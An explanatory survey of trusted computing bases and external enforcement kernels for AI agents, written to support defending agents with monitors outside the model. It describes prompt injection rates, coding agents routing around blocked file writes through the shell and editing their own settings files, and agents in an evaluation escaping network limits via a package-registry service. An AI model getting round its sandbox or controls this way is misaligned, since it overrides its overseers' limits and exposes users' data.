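# Immutable kernels and trusted computing bases for enforcing policy on AI agents

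## What are a trusted computing base and an immutable kernel?

A trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, software and settings whose failure could break a computer system's security policy. The idea comes from American military computing of the 1970s, when the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Engineers now apply it to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model and a surrounding program that together act through tools such as a command shell, files and the network. The agent's policy states explicitly which actions and data flows it may cause, and someone other than the agent sets that policy. An enforcement kernel is a small program outside the agent that checks the agent's requests against the policy before they take effect. A claim that the kernel is immutable means that some party cannot change it for some period, and the claim is vague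 unless it specifies both the party and the period.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, usually called the harness, turns some of that text into action. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the core of the harness is a loop between the user, the model and the tools, according to the company's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. In each round, the harness sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns either an answer to the user or a tool call, which is text that names a tool and its arguments, such as the shell and a command to run in it. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the record and starts the next round. Developers can swap the model because the Codex command-line program does not depend on any particular one, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals*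 (2026).

The model never opens a file itself. Another program always does it, so a check can be placed between the model's request and the action. Sharma and Shah (2026) base their whole design in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* on this separation. They treat the model's output as a proposal that has no effect until deterministic code (code that always gives the same output for the same input) authorizes it.

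The check can go in several places. A developer can write a rule into the prompt or have the harness ask the user for approval. A second model can review each command before it runs, which many production harnesses already do, according to *Tether* (2026). The check can also sit at the edge of a sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent's programs run, because file accesses and network connections must cross that edge. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of agents as operating systems, rules out the prompt because a rule written there reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted data it should control. A reviewing model has a related weakness, since it too reads text that the agent has influenced. On this account, the check must sit outside the model and must also cover every path to an effect.

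### Anderson's three requirements

That demand is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) explained to the US Air Force why cleared and uncleared users could not safely share a computer. Existing defenses kept outsiders away from the machine but did nothing about what Anderson called the malicious user, someone with legitimate access who can write and run arbitrary programs and uses them to subvert the operating system from within. An AI agent with a shell is in much the same position, whether or not it is malicious.

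Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, the idea that the system checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorized references. The list is like a table with a row for each subject (a user or a program), a column for each object (a file, a device or another program) and the permitted operations, such as read or write, in the cells. Anderson called the hardware and software that implement this idea the "reference validation mechanism", but later writers mostly call them the reference monitor. An enforcement kernel does the same job for an agent.

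The mechanism had to meet three requirements:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If the monitored party can alter the monitor, its checks are worth nothing. The more modest current term is tamper resistance, and it extends to the policy and the monitor's records.
2. It must always be invoked. This is now called complete mediation: every route to a protected action passes the monitor. Anderson drew a strict consequence. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small.
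3. It must be small enough for people to analyze and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it meets the other two.

Anderson applied these requirements to the Honeywell HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware had a bounds register that kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a simple reference monitor. But to read or write a device, the program had to call the operating system, and most of the operating system ran with bounds checking switched off, so the monitor was not always invoked. If GCOS III itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze, and penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. The requirements conflict here because the easy way to close a gap in mediation is to count more code as part of the monitor, and more code is harder to check.

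The "small enough" requirement sets no specific size limit. *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), a specification written at the research organization MITRE, restated the three requirements as complete, self-protecting and verifiable. The last term makes clear that the kernel had to be small so that people could verify it, so a larger kernel could qualify if the methods for checking it improved.

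Anderson also listed what the concept leaves out. It assumes that the system knows who its users are, that guards and locks protect the machine, and that the hardware works properly. Anderson judged from experience with large shared systems that hardware faults had little effect on security, apart from a few isolated incidents.

### From the security kernel to the trusted computing base

Anderson called the software part of the reference monitor and its access controls the "security kernel". The attraction was that designers could gather everything critical to security in one place, prove that place correct, and stop worrying about the rest. (An enforcement kernel inherits the name and the hope. It need not be the kernel of an operating system, and it can run as an ordinary program on a separate machine.)

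Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, explained why the hope had not come true, using the example of a print spooler, the program that queues documents for a shared printer. On a military system the spooler must read documents of every classification, so it runs at the highest level. After printing, it has to delete the queued files, including those at lower levels. The kernel blocks this because its rules stop programs from modifying anything below their own level, so that they can't copy secrets downward. Designers therefore exempted the spooler from the rule and called it a "trusted process". Real systems accumulated many such exemptions, each for a program outside the kernel that could break the policy. Rushby concluded that the kernel and the trusted processes had to be verified together, and this combination was the trusted computing base.

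Nibaldi had already defined the TCB as the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system. The lasting definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), commonly known as the Orange Book, which defines the TCB as the totality of protection mechanisms, "including hardware, firmware, and software", that together enforce a security policy. Anything outside the TCB must be unable to break the protection, however badly it behaves. The Orange Book uses the broad term partly to cover systems without a small kernel, and it allows for a TCB that is the entire computer. Every system that enforces a policy therefore has a TCB, and designers compete to make theirs as small as possible. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the desirable case, in which security depends on a small amount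 of hardware and software, and a much larger amount can misbehave without compromising security.

The TCB also includes settings, because even a flawless monitor will permit the wrong actions if its policy names the wrong folder. Lecture slides by the computer scientist Butler Lampson list configuration as part of the TCB, along with hardware and software, and a version hosted by Microsoft (2016) adds that people usually overlook it. Its examples of configuration are which software has privileges, who is in the password database, and which other machines the network accepts.

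In all of these definitions, "trusted" means relied upon. A trusted component is one whose failure can break the policy, while a trustworthy component is one that people have good reason to expect will not fail. Putting a component in the base makes it trusted but does not make it trustworthy. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, includes in its base two classifiers built on language models. One filters the content that reaches the agent, and the other validates the agent's actions. Their verdicts directly affect what gets through, so they are trusted whatever their error rate, and *AgentKernel* lists this among its open problems. Sharma and Shah keep such classifiers outside the base, even where a policy decision depends on one, for example to say whether a document is sensitive. That keeps the core of their design deterministic, but it fits poorly with the definition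 of "trusted", since a wrong label could still let the document out.

Rushby's remedy was to split a system into isolated parts with very few communication lines between them. In one example, a device sits between a computer and a network and encrypts outgoing data. Packet headers cannot go through the encryption unit, so they travel around it in readable form over a bypass. The software on the computer's side is too large to verify and might send secret text over the bypass, so Rushby puts a small "censor" on that line to check that the traffic looks like legitimate headers. The censor is then the only software with a security-critical task. The same layout applies to an AI agent if a language model replaces the unverifiable software and the enforcement kernel replaces the censor. The same limit applies too, since Rushby expected a simple censor to reduce illicit communication to an acceptable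 rate but not to stop it.

### Three senses of "immutable"

Tamper resistance concerns the monitored party. "Immutable" sounds stronger, and people use it for at least three different conditions.

| Sense | What keeps the kernel fixed | Who can still change it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot write to it | Isolation puts the kernel's code, policy and records beyond the reach of the agent's programs | The machine's administrator and the kernel's supplier, at any time, and anyone who takes over their accounts |
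| Nobody can change it while it runs | The machine loads the kernel once, and a lower layer then locks its memory until the next restart | Whoever controls what the machine loads next time, and whoever controls the layer that holds the lock |
| It is fixed in silicon | The manufacturer makes the code part of the chip | The designer before manufacture, and afterwards only someone who replaces the chip |

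Ordinary processors have long supported the weakest of these. Nibaldi described how hardware gives software different levels of privilege, so that a program at a lower level cannot rewrite one at a higher level or use the instructions that would change how privileges are assigned. The protection holds only while nothing untrusted runs at the top level. The administrator can still change everything, so the kernel is not protected from an agent that has the administrator's password.

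Locking the running kernel removes that route until the machine restarts. An attacker can still target the stored copy that the machine will restart from, and startup checks are meant to catch changes to it. Putting the kernel in silicon removes the stored copy as a target too, but then nobody can repair a mistake. Designers therefore tend to put only a small first piece of code in silicon and have it check the rest. Even the Orange Book's definition of read-only memory is qualified, requiring only that the contents cannot change "during normal computer processing".

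A kernel can also be immutable while its policy can still be changed. Nibaldi recommended separating policy from mechanism, so that a hospital and a bank could use the same verified mechanism with different rules, without verifying it again. But this means that anyone who can edit the rules can change what the kernel permits without modifying the kernel itself. Anyone who claims that a kernel is immutable therefore has to include the rules in that claim or say who can write them.

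### A coding agent and its base

For example, a coding agent on a developer's computer might have a policy with four parts. The agent may read and edit files in one project folder. It may download software packages from one registry, an online library of reusable code. It may never read the key file, which is stored elsewhere on the computer and holds passwords and access tokens. It may not send data anywhere except the registry.

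The harness, the shell, the compiler and the project's tests run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The enforcement kernel runs outside it, on the real computer (the host), and handles every request for a file or a network connection. A component belongs to the trusted computing base if an attacker who controlled it could break the policy.

| Component | In the base? | What happens if it fails or turns hostile |
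|---|---|---|
| Enforcement kernel | Yes | It can let any request through |
| Policy settings: folder, registry address, forbidden file | Yes | One wrong path can expose the keys |
| Virtual machine software and host operating system | Yes | The agent can reach files or the network without a check |
| Processor, memory and firmware | Yes | They can alter the kernel or expose what it protects |
| Download service on the host | Yes | It can forward data to any address |
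| The model, its prompt and the harness | No | They send forbidden requests, which the kernel refuses |
| Shell, compiler and tests in the virtual machine | No | They can ruin the project's code but cannot reach the keys |
| Project files and downloaded packages | No | They can mislead the agent or run hostile code, with the agent's permissions only |

This sorting largely follows two recent accounts. *Kairos* (2026), a design for checking an agent's effects at the system boundary, puts the isolation layer, the monitor and the host in the base and assumes that the agent may be fully adversarial. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, also includes the policy. It generally excludes tools but includes any part of a tool that enforcement needs.

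The download service is such a part, and it is easy to miss because fetching packages looks like a convenience with little to do with security. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents under internal evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards disabled, got around their network restrictions through a shared package-registry service. The sandbox blocked direct connections, but the service could make outbound requests on the agents' behalf, which made it part of the trusted computing base whether or not anyone had listed it.

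Most coding agents use a model on its provider's servers, so they send parts of the project off the computer in every round of the loop. The ban on sending data elsewhere needs an exception for this connection. *Kairos* makes the same exception, treating the connection as internal and assuming that the provider does not collude with an attacker. The developer in the example therefore relies on the provider not to share what it receives, but does not rely on the model for anything.

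Which components belong to the trusted computing base also depends on the policy. The compiler is outside it because none of the four rules covers whether the finished program is sound. If another rule required the program to contain no hidden backdoor, the compiler would be inside. The host operating system is inside in both cases. A general-purpose operating system today is far larger than the one Anderson judged too big to analyze, so a tiny enforcement kernel running on top of it fails the third requirement when everything the kernel depends on is included.

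## Why enforce policy outside the agent?

A rule that has to hold every time needs an external enforcement kernel that the agent cannot write to. Nobody can guarantee what a language model will do on every input, and if a check runs where the agent can write, the agent can alter it or go around it. For a rule that only has to hold most of the time, training the model may be enough, and it is often cheaper.

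*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes a strict version of this position and treats the model as untrusted, whatever the cause of its error. The model may have obeyed an attacker's text, misread an ambiguous request or behaved differently on a second run. The cause doesn't affect the kernel's decision, because the kernel checks only the requested action. In the package-registry incident at OpenAI, no outside attacker was directing the agents.

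### What nobody can guarantee about a model

The best-studied cause of error is prompt injection. An attacker puts instructions into material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a comment in a file, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this works on agents that use a command shell. It combined 40 ordinary tasks with 56 attacks and ran 19 models without defenses, for 26,220 attacked runs. Another model judged the agent compromised in 19.6% of runs on average across the models. The highest rate for any model was 41.9% and the lowest was 3.2%, though a spending limit cut short the runs of the model with the lowest rate.

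Outright refusals were rare, at 1% or less for every model. GPT-5 finished the real task in 94% of attacked runs, often while also carrying out the injected instructions, so a user who looked only at the result might not have noticed the attack. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.4, and current models may do better. But newer models were not consistently safer in this test, with GPT-5 at 26.3% and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo at 16.8%.

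Better training can lower such rates, but two theoretical papers argue that it cannot guarantee a rate of zero. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) starts from how a typical harness joins the developer's rules, the user's request and any retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The labels that mark who wrote what are also tokens, and an attacker can write the same ones. The model has to infer from the text itself whether a passage is a command or data, and an attacker can imitate whatever features it relies on. Older systems solved the equivalent problem by keeping the two apart. For example, a processor checks a permission setting to determine whether the contents of memory are executable code, instead of guessing from the contents themselves.

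Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give part of this argument a mathematical form. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with each equally likely. The lowest error rate that any observer can achieve is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation are, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). If TV is 0.9, the best possible observer is still wrong 5% of the time. The error disappears only if trusted and untrusted text never produce the same representation. For single tokens there is clearly overlap, since the word "the" starts out as the same vector wherever it comes from. Deeper in the model, where representations also carry context, Pant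 and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. They have a separate argument about coverage. An attacker can encode the same request in endlessly many ways, and training covers only finitely many of them, so training cannot certify that the model will treat them all alike.

Neither paper shows that a particular model will fail. A probability above zero could be one in a billion, and Bhattarai and Vu limit their theorem to guarantees, leaving open how often attacks succeed. The lack of a guarantee matters most when one failure is enough, as with the coding agent's key file, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give the attacker better than even odds. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns which wordings work can do better than that.

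### Checks that the agent can reach

A policy check can still fail even if it is ordinary deterministic code inside the harness. *Ring-0 by Default* shows how in thirteen experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The researchers ran each agent in a container with no route to the internet. In some runs they replaced the model with a script that issued the tool calls directly, which showed what the harness would block whatever the model did.

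Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in "bypass" mode, the most permissive setting, but a shell command wrote to the same place. With a real model in control, the agent used the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. The model need not have been hostile, since it had a task to finish, one tool had failed, and another was available.

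The agents could also write to files that govern them. In bypass mode, all three could write to their own settings file, and Gemini CLI could also do so in a more restrictive mode. The experiment did not test whether the programs then adopted the changed settings. When a session resumed, all three loaded a forged transcript entry as a genuine message from the user. Claude Code and Codex CLI can use a second model to review actions, and neither went ahead with an action when the reviewer's reply was malformed or missing. But Codex CLI kept its reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent could write to.

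Users have to choose bypass mode. By default, Codex CLI runs commands in a sandbox that the operating system enforces, and Claude Code asks the user for approval. The underlying problem is that the harness and the agent's shell commands normally run under the same user account. Without a sandbox, the operating system gives both the same access, so the shell can usually write whatever the harness can.

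With the check outside, a designer can promise more. The confinement in *Kairos*, which covers the agent and every process it starts, provides three guarantees, however the agent behaves and however the monitor decides:

- Every effect that leaves the environment passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible until the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

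These guarantees depend mainly on the monitored channels being the only ways out and on the host and the monitor working correctly. The main benefit is that they require no assumptions about how the model behaves.

These guarantees do not determine which effects the monitor should release. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorization security, which means stopping actions that the policy forbids, from overall safety. An agent with permission to send email can send a harmful email, and this kind of boundary will not prevent it.

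### Eleven attacks on real agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* tests its position against eleven published attacks on agents, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and the coding agent Devin. For each attack, it identifies the security principles that failed, and in most cases more than one did.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks in which it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data does not reach, or steer, places that it should not | 11 |
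| Least privilege | Each component has only the permissions that its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | Every route to a protected action passes a check | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | The agent cannot alter the monitor, its policy or its records | 2 |
| Human weak link | Security does not rest on a person noticing the problem | 2 |

One of the two tampering cases involved Amp, a coding agent that could edit its own settings file, including the list of commands it could run without asking. The paper proposes making such files immutable to the agent and requiring human approval for changes. It also mentions tamper resistance in its written account of an attack on the code editor Cursor, but its table does not mark tamper resistance for that attack, so the count could reasonably be three.

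In the other eight or nine cases, the attacker succeeded without altering the rules, so making the rules unchangeable would not have helped. In one, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, copied a user's personal details from a site where the user was logged in and pasted them into a page that the attacker controlled. The written analysis lists only information flow as the failure. The agent could ordinarily open pages, copy and paste. To stop the leak, a kernel would have needed a rule about where data from the first site could go and a way to track that data.

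Tamper resistance still matters. The researchers selected the eleven attacks as examples, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each failure is. Information flow is also a broad category, covering almost any case in which outside text steers an agent. And attackers had little reason to alter protections that were already letting them through. If designers close the open flows, attackers will have more reason to alter the monitor.

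### Rules inside a program that can rewrite itself

An agent might in principle be designed to protect its own rules. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026) ruled this out for one class of programs. Each of these programs carries a description of itself from which it can reconstruct its complete source code. On each pass through a loop, it reads its source, simulates it for a limited number of steps, evaluates the outcome and produces a modified source, which runs next.

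Their main theorem is that any source code can be reached through a finite series of these modifications, and that every program along the way still works. The proof uses a modification routine that counts through all possible strings, shortest first, and stores each one as inert data. Eventually it stores the target code, and one more step makes the target the running program. The program can even replace the part that does the modifying, by storing the new version, handing control to it and then overwriting the old one.

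If a program can rewrite its own source, some series of modifications removes any safety rule written there, because the rule is text like any other. An evaluator that vetoes such changes is also part of the source, so the program can remove the evaluator too. Zhang and colleagues call this result "no internal hard invariants". Only a boundary that the program cannot write to, whether in external software, in hardware or in an institution, can preserve a rule unconditionally.

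The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that the program has access to its whole source and that every working part is open to change. It also shows only that the program could remove the rule, not that it is likely to. The proof supplies a convenient modification routine and an evaluator that accepts everything, and a program with a strict evaluator might never remove it. The proof does establish that the program can remove the rule without breaking itself on the way, and that another internal check would not help. Beyond that, the conclusion is arguably close to the premise, since a program that can write everywhere obviously has no protected region.

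Deployed agents do not meet these conditions. Zhang and colleagues found no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights, the learned numbers that determine their behavior, and the weights are far too large to fit in a model's input. The harness comes closer to meeting the conditions because it is ordinary code. The experimental system Gödel Agent rewrites its own harness code but not the model that the code calls. An agent that changes in this way also makes it harder to keep an outside kernel fixed. The coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default* could change their settings, saved notes and, in two cases, transcripts. For those files, the conclusion follows without a theorem, because the agent can overwrite any rule stored in them.

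### The case for defending the model itself

Training does make models harder to attack. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes how to train a model to ignore instructions in the part of its input that holds untrusted data. In its training set, 90% of the examples contain simulated injections, half at the beginning of the data and half at the end. When the injections came only at the end, the model learned a shortcut and ignored a legitimate prompt in that position. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often against the trained models than against the Llama models they were built from, falling from 25.8% to 11.5% for the smaller model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the larger.

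A rule in the prompt can stop most attacks, although it guarantees nothing. Nguyen and colleagues put the user's task in brackets, told the model to follow nothing else, and repeated the reminder after every observation. On a set of especially vulnerable tasks, this cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%.

External controls did badly in the same study. The team adapted two of them, Progent and CaMeL, to agents that use a shell. Progent checks each action against a list of permissions the task needs, and CaMeL derives the permitted data flows from the user's request alone. Neither measurably reduced attack success for any of five models. Under Progent, the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, and task completion fell by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with data.

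This is the best evidence against the external approach, but it is not conclusive. The original Progent checks structured tool calls, and the original CaMeL replaces the whole agent loop. The adapted versions had to interpret free-form shell commands, and Nguyen and colleagues confine their conclusion to these adaptations. The scoring also favors defenses that change the model, because the judge could count a run as compromised if the model's reasoning had adopted the attacker's goal, even when the control had blocked the command. The loss of completed tasks is harder to dismiss, since a strict policy on something as flexible as a shell blocks a lot of legitimate work.

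*ReasAlign* (2026), which proposes another training method, similarly argues that external defenses are expensive to deploy because they need sophisticated policies and complex designs. Models are also better than formal rules at understanding context. A rule can name a file or a network address, but whether a message is "sensitive" or "harmful" depends on the situation. In the *Ring-0 by Default* tests, the two model-based reviewers approved 44 of the 45 harmless actions that reached them, although the tests did not include attempts to get a harmful action approved.

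Training a model to resist injections does not necessarily improve this kind of judgment. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports a test in which an agent was allowed to send email only with proper authorization. Under restrictive instructions, an ordinary Llama model sent the email anyway in 54.0% of cases where the incoming message claimed authority. A version trained to resist injection did so in 88.2%. One explanation the paper offers is that the training taught the model to recognize what injections typically look like, which doesn't help it decide who has authorized what.

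### Combining the two

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that developers can have both if the authorization of protected actions stays independent of the model. The model interprets the request and plans the work, and a separate mechanism decides which actions may take effect. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives similar advice, arguing that training and prompts improve behavior but "remain statistical". A prompt can label a retrieved document as untrusted, but the system should also prevent the document from setting permissions, changing the policy or erasing logs. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine defense configurations against attacks that adapted over up to 500 rounds, and it also recommends deterministic checks in application code.

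The kernel's authorization stays independent of a reviewing model if an action needs approval from both. An attacker who fools the model still cannot get a forbidden action past the kernel, and an overcautious model only blocks some useful work. But if the model can overrule the kernel, or if a model writes the policy that the kernel enforces, that model becomes part of the trusted computing base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls such a base "unpredictably probabilistic". Adding a second model as a guard does not solve the problem, because attackers can craft inputs that get past both models.

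An explicit policy is also safer to tighten. As long as enforcement works and the rules keep their meaning, removing a permission never allows an action that the policy already excluded. Retraining a model offers no such assurance, since fixing one behavior may disturb another.

For the coding agent, the kernel would protect the key file no matter how persuasive the text the model had read. It could not determine whether a package from the registry was malicious or whether an edit was what the developer wanted. A well-trained model or a reviewer might judge both quite well. An occasional mistake in those judgments would not expose the keys unless the agent also found a flaw in the kernel or something beneath it.

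## How does an enforcement kernel stop a forbidden action?

An enforcement kernel stops a forbidden action by not carrying it out. The agent's programs can't access the network or the user's files directly. They can only send requests to the kernel, which either performs the action for them or returns an error. This works without the agent's cooperation, as long as the programs can't bypass the kernel and the kernel has enough information to tell a forbidden request from a permitted one. Both conditions depend largely on where the kernel is placed in the system.

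### Two requests from the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example needs a date library. It runs an install command, which requests the package from the registry. An attacker has hidden a script in the package, and during installation the script tries to upload a project file to the attacker's server. The policy permits the download and forbids the upload. Both requests go through interception, identification, policy lookup, decision, execution and logging.

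Each program tries to open an ordinary network connection, but the virtual machine's only network link leads to a proxy, a relay program that belongs to the kernel. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, has a similar arrangement. A program there that ignores its proxy settings still can't reach anything else, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the sandbox trusts certificates that the proxy issues, which lets the proxy decrypt each request, inspect it and encrypt it again before sending it on.

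The kernel then identifies the intercepted action, which is a download from the registry in one case and an upload to an unfamiliar address in the other. A monitor that shares an operating system with the agent can also identify the program responsible. OpenShell, for example, looks up which program file opened the connection and, on first use, computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. If the file later changes, the hash no longer matches and the proxy refuses the connection.

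The same request can also be written in many ways, and an attacker will look for one that the rules miss. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gateway that converts every request to a standard form before checking it. In the paper's example, three versions of one email have their fields in different orders, and one version also has a stray space and an empty field. All three become the same string of bytes. This is safe only if the kernel also executes the standard form. Otherwise, the action it performs could differ from the one it checked.

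Next, the kernel looks for a rule that permits the request, and refuses if it finds none. The list of permitted servers includes the registry but not the attacker's server, so the kernel refuses the attacker's server even if the developer never foresaw its address. A fail-closed kernel also refuses when its own check fails, for example because the policy is missing or the check takes too long. Fatmi's prototype denied or deferred the action in all 200 tests of a timeout or an emergency stop.

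The proxy executes the download by connecting to the registry and passing the package back. For the upload, it returns an error and sends nothing. Some designs leave execution to a separate tool, which needs proof that the kernel approved the request. In Fatmi's design, the kernel issues a signed permit tied to the standard form of the request and the current version of the policy, and the tool rejects any request without one. None of 10,000 direct calls to the tool succeeded. But the paper reports a "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by its own formula means that about 7 in every 10,000 attempts executed without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to injected faults and deliberately malformed requests, which does not explain why any of them ran.

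Finally, the kernel logs both decisions. Each entry in Fatmi's log contains a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. An attacker who could rewrite the whole log could also recompute every hash, so the log must be stored where the agent cannot write to it. The sequence from standard form to log entry took a median of 2.24 milliseconds on an ordinary workstation.

Protecting the key file is simpler. The host shares only the project folder with the virtual machine, so the path to the keys does not exist inside the virtual machine.

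### Three places for the monitor

A monitor can check tool calls, operating-system calls or traffic at the edge of a virtual machine. One placed farther from the agent covers more of the routes the agent could use but gets less information about what each action means.

A tool gateway sits between the harness and the tools. It receives the tool's name and labelled arguments, so it can distinguish an email's recipient from its text. This works well when each tool does one thing. *Tether* gives the example of a rule against uploading any file that the agent copied from a certain data file and has not rewritten since. The rule is precise when the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, but it becomes an approximation with a general shell tool, because each event is just a command string.

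The gateway also misses what a tool does after it starts. For example, it can approve a command that runs the project's tests but miss an upload that one of those tests performs. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters using 38 rules, such as running the tests before committing code, from the instruction files of 15 software projects. For each rule, a coding agent produced two sequences of actions that complied and three that did not, for 190 in all. The violations used a direct tool call, a script that the agent wrote and then ran, or an action hidden behind a harmless-looking file.

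Three methods that check tool calls detected 34% to 40% of the 114 violations, and almost none of the hidden ones. The team's system, which detected 77.2%, enforces rules inside the Linux kernel, where they can also cover hidden actions. Most of its errors came from the rules, which a language model had translated from English. Some were too narrow and missed violations, and rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 false alarms. After the model revised the rules once, detection rose to 94.7%.

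Linux has a built-in facility for this kind of restriction. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains how a program can give up access to files and network ports before it starts other programs. A launcher would apply the rules to itself and then start the agent. For as long as they run, the agent and any programs it starts can add restrictions but cannot remove existing ones. Access is allowed only if every layer of rules permits it. The administrator can still start another agent without these restrictions.

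Landlock could keep the coding agent out of the key file, but it couldn't enforce the whole policy:

- Its network rules specify ports and not addresses. The registry and the attacker's server can both use the standard port for encrypted web traffic.
- A file that was already open when the rules took effect is exempt, so a careless launcher could hand the agent an open key file.
- Some file operations remain unrestricted. For example, a program might still be able to look up the key file's size and the time of its last change.
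- Older versions of Linux support fewer restrictions, and Salaün recommends that programs apply whichever ones are available.

Landlock also doesn't track what a program has read. As *ContractWarden* (2026) points out, it cannot by itself express a rule that restricts sending data after the agent has read a particular file, especially if the data first passes through another file. Zheng and colleagues add this tracking. In their system, a process that reads a secret file acquires a label, which spreads to whatever the process writes or starts, and a rule can block labelled processes from the network. The checks added 1.9% to the running time of a typical agent workload and at most 8.4% to a much heavier job, compiling the Linux kernel.

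These checks also have gaps. A rule that looks for the command "git" misses a Git program the agent wrote itself, although that program's file and network calls remain visible. One type of rule blocks an operation before it happens, but another kills the process only afterward. The monitor also shares the Linux kernel with the agent. Zheng and colleagues exclude attacks on that kernel, so their results do not cover an agent that can exploit a kernel flaw.

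A monitor outside a virtual machine does not share an operating system with the agent inside it. Even if the agent takes over the whole virtual machine, its requests still have to pass through the monitor. However, the monitor receives only file operations and network requests, and has to infer their purpose from paths, addresses and contents.

| Position | What it observes | What it misses | What the agent must break to escape it |
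|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | Tool names and labelled arguments | Actions of scripts and programs that a tool starts | Often nothing, if it has a general shell |
| Operating system | Each program's file, network and process calls | The purpose of a call, and anything the chosen rules leave out | The operating system that it already runs on |
| Virtual-machine boundary | File operations and network requests that leave the machine | Which tool or program was responsible, and everything that stays inside | The virtual machine software or the host |

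The positions are not exclusive. A gateway can apply detailed rules to ordinary tool calls while the outer boundary catches whatever avoids the gateway.

### OpenShell and its defaults

OpenShell combines several of these checks. It uses Landlock for files, another Linux feature to block dangerous system calls, and the proxy for the network. It fixes the file and process rules when it creates the sandbox, as NVIDIA's overview describes, but an operator can change the network rules while the agent is working. If the agent requests an address not on the list, the proxy refuses and shows the request to the operator. An approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox, so a series of reasonable approvals can leave the agent with much wider access than it started with.

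For some services, OpenShell can allow reads and block writes through the same interface. According to NVIDIA, it also keeps real passwords and access tokens away from the agent and inserts them into a request only after the request has passed the checks. This would prevent the agent from leaking them.

The proxy refuses unlisted addresses by default, but two other defaults in NVIDIA's security guide do not fail closed. If the machine does not support Landlock, or if OpenShell cannot open one of the listed paths, the sandbox starts without those restrictions and records a high-severity warning. When an operator writes rules about individual requests to a permitted address, the proxy by default logs violations but still forwards the traffic. NVIDIA recommends starting this way because untested rules can break the agent's work. Both settings have a strict alternative, but under the defaults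 OpenShell may record a forbidden action without stopping it.

NVIDIA's design has also moved the supervisor, which enforces policy locally, out of the sandbox. *How OpenShell Works* describes a supervisor that runs inside every sandbox workload, but by October 2026, NVIDIA (2026) described one that runs completely separately from the sandbox. This gives a compromised agent less to attack, because its programs no longer share a workload with the component that checks them.

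### Holding an action until there is more evidence

Most of these monitors have to allow or refuse an action when it arrives, but the evidence needed to decide sometimes comes later. *Kairos* gives the example of an agent that follows an online guide to set up a code repository. One step in the guide is to install a pre-commit hook, a script that runs automatically before each new version of the code is saved. Many legitimate guides include the same step, so refusing the hook would break ordinary setups, but allowing it may leave a malicious script in the repository. The hook can be recognized as malicious only when it runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside server.

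*Kairos* therefore lets its monitor defer a decision. The monitor holds the write while the agent carries on as if the write had succeeded. When the agent commits its code, the hook runs inside the virtual machine and tries to send the key, but the policy blocks the attempt. Once that attempt is recorded, a separate decision-maker discards the hook, which never reached the real project folder. Theorists have shown that a monitor able to hold actions can strictly enforce more policies than one that can only allow an action or halt the program.

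The monitor treats everything that crosses the boundary as an event with five parts:

e = (ch, dir, op, obj, v)

Here ch is the channel, which is "file", "net" or "ctrl" (the terminal through which the user gives the task and receives the answer). dir is the direction, in or out, op is the operation, obj is the path, address or person at the other end, and v is the content. The coding agent's download would be (net, out, GET, registry address, package name), and the malicious upload would be (net, out, POST, attacker's address, file contents). An event does not record whether a tool call or a script caused it.

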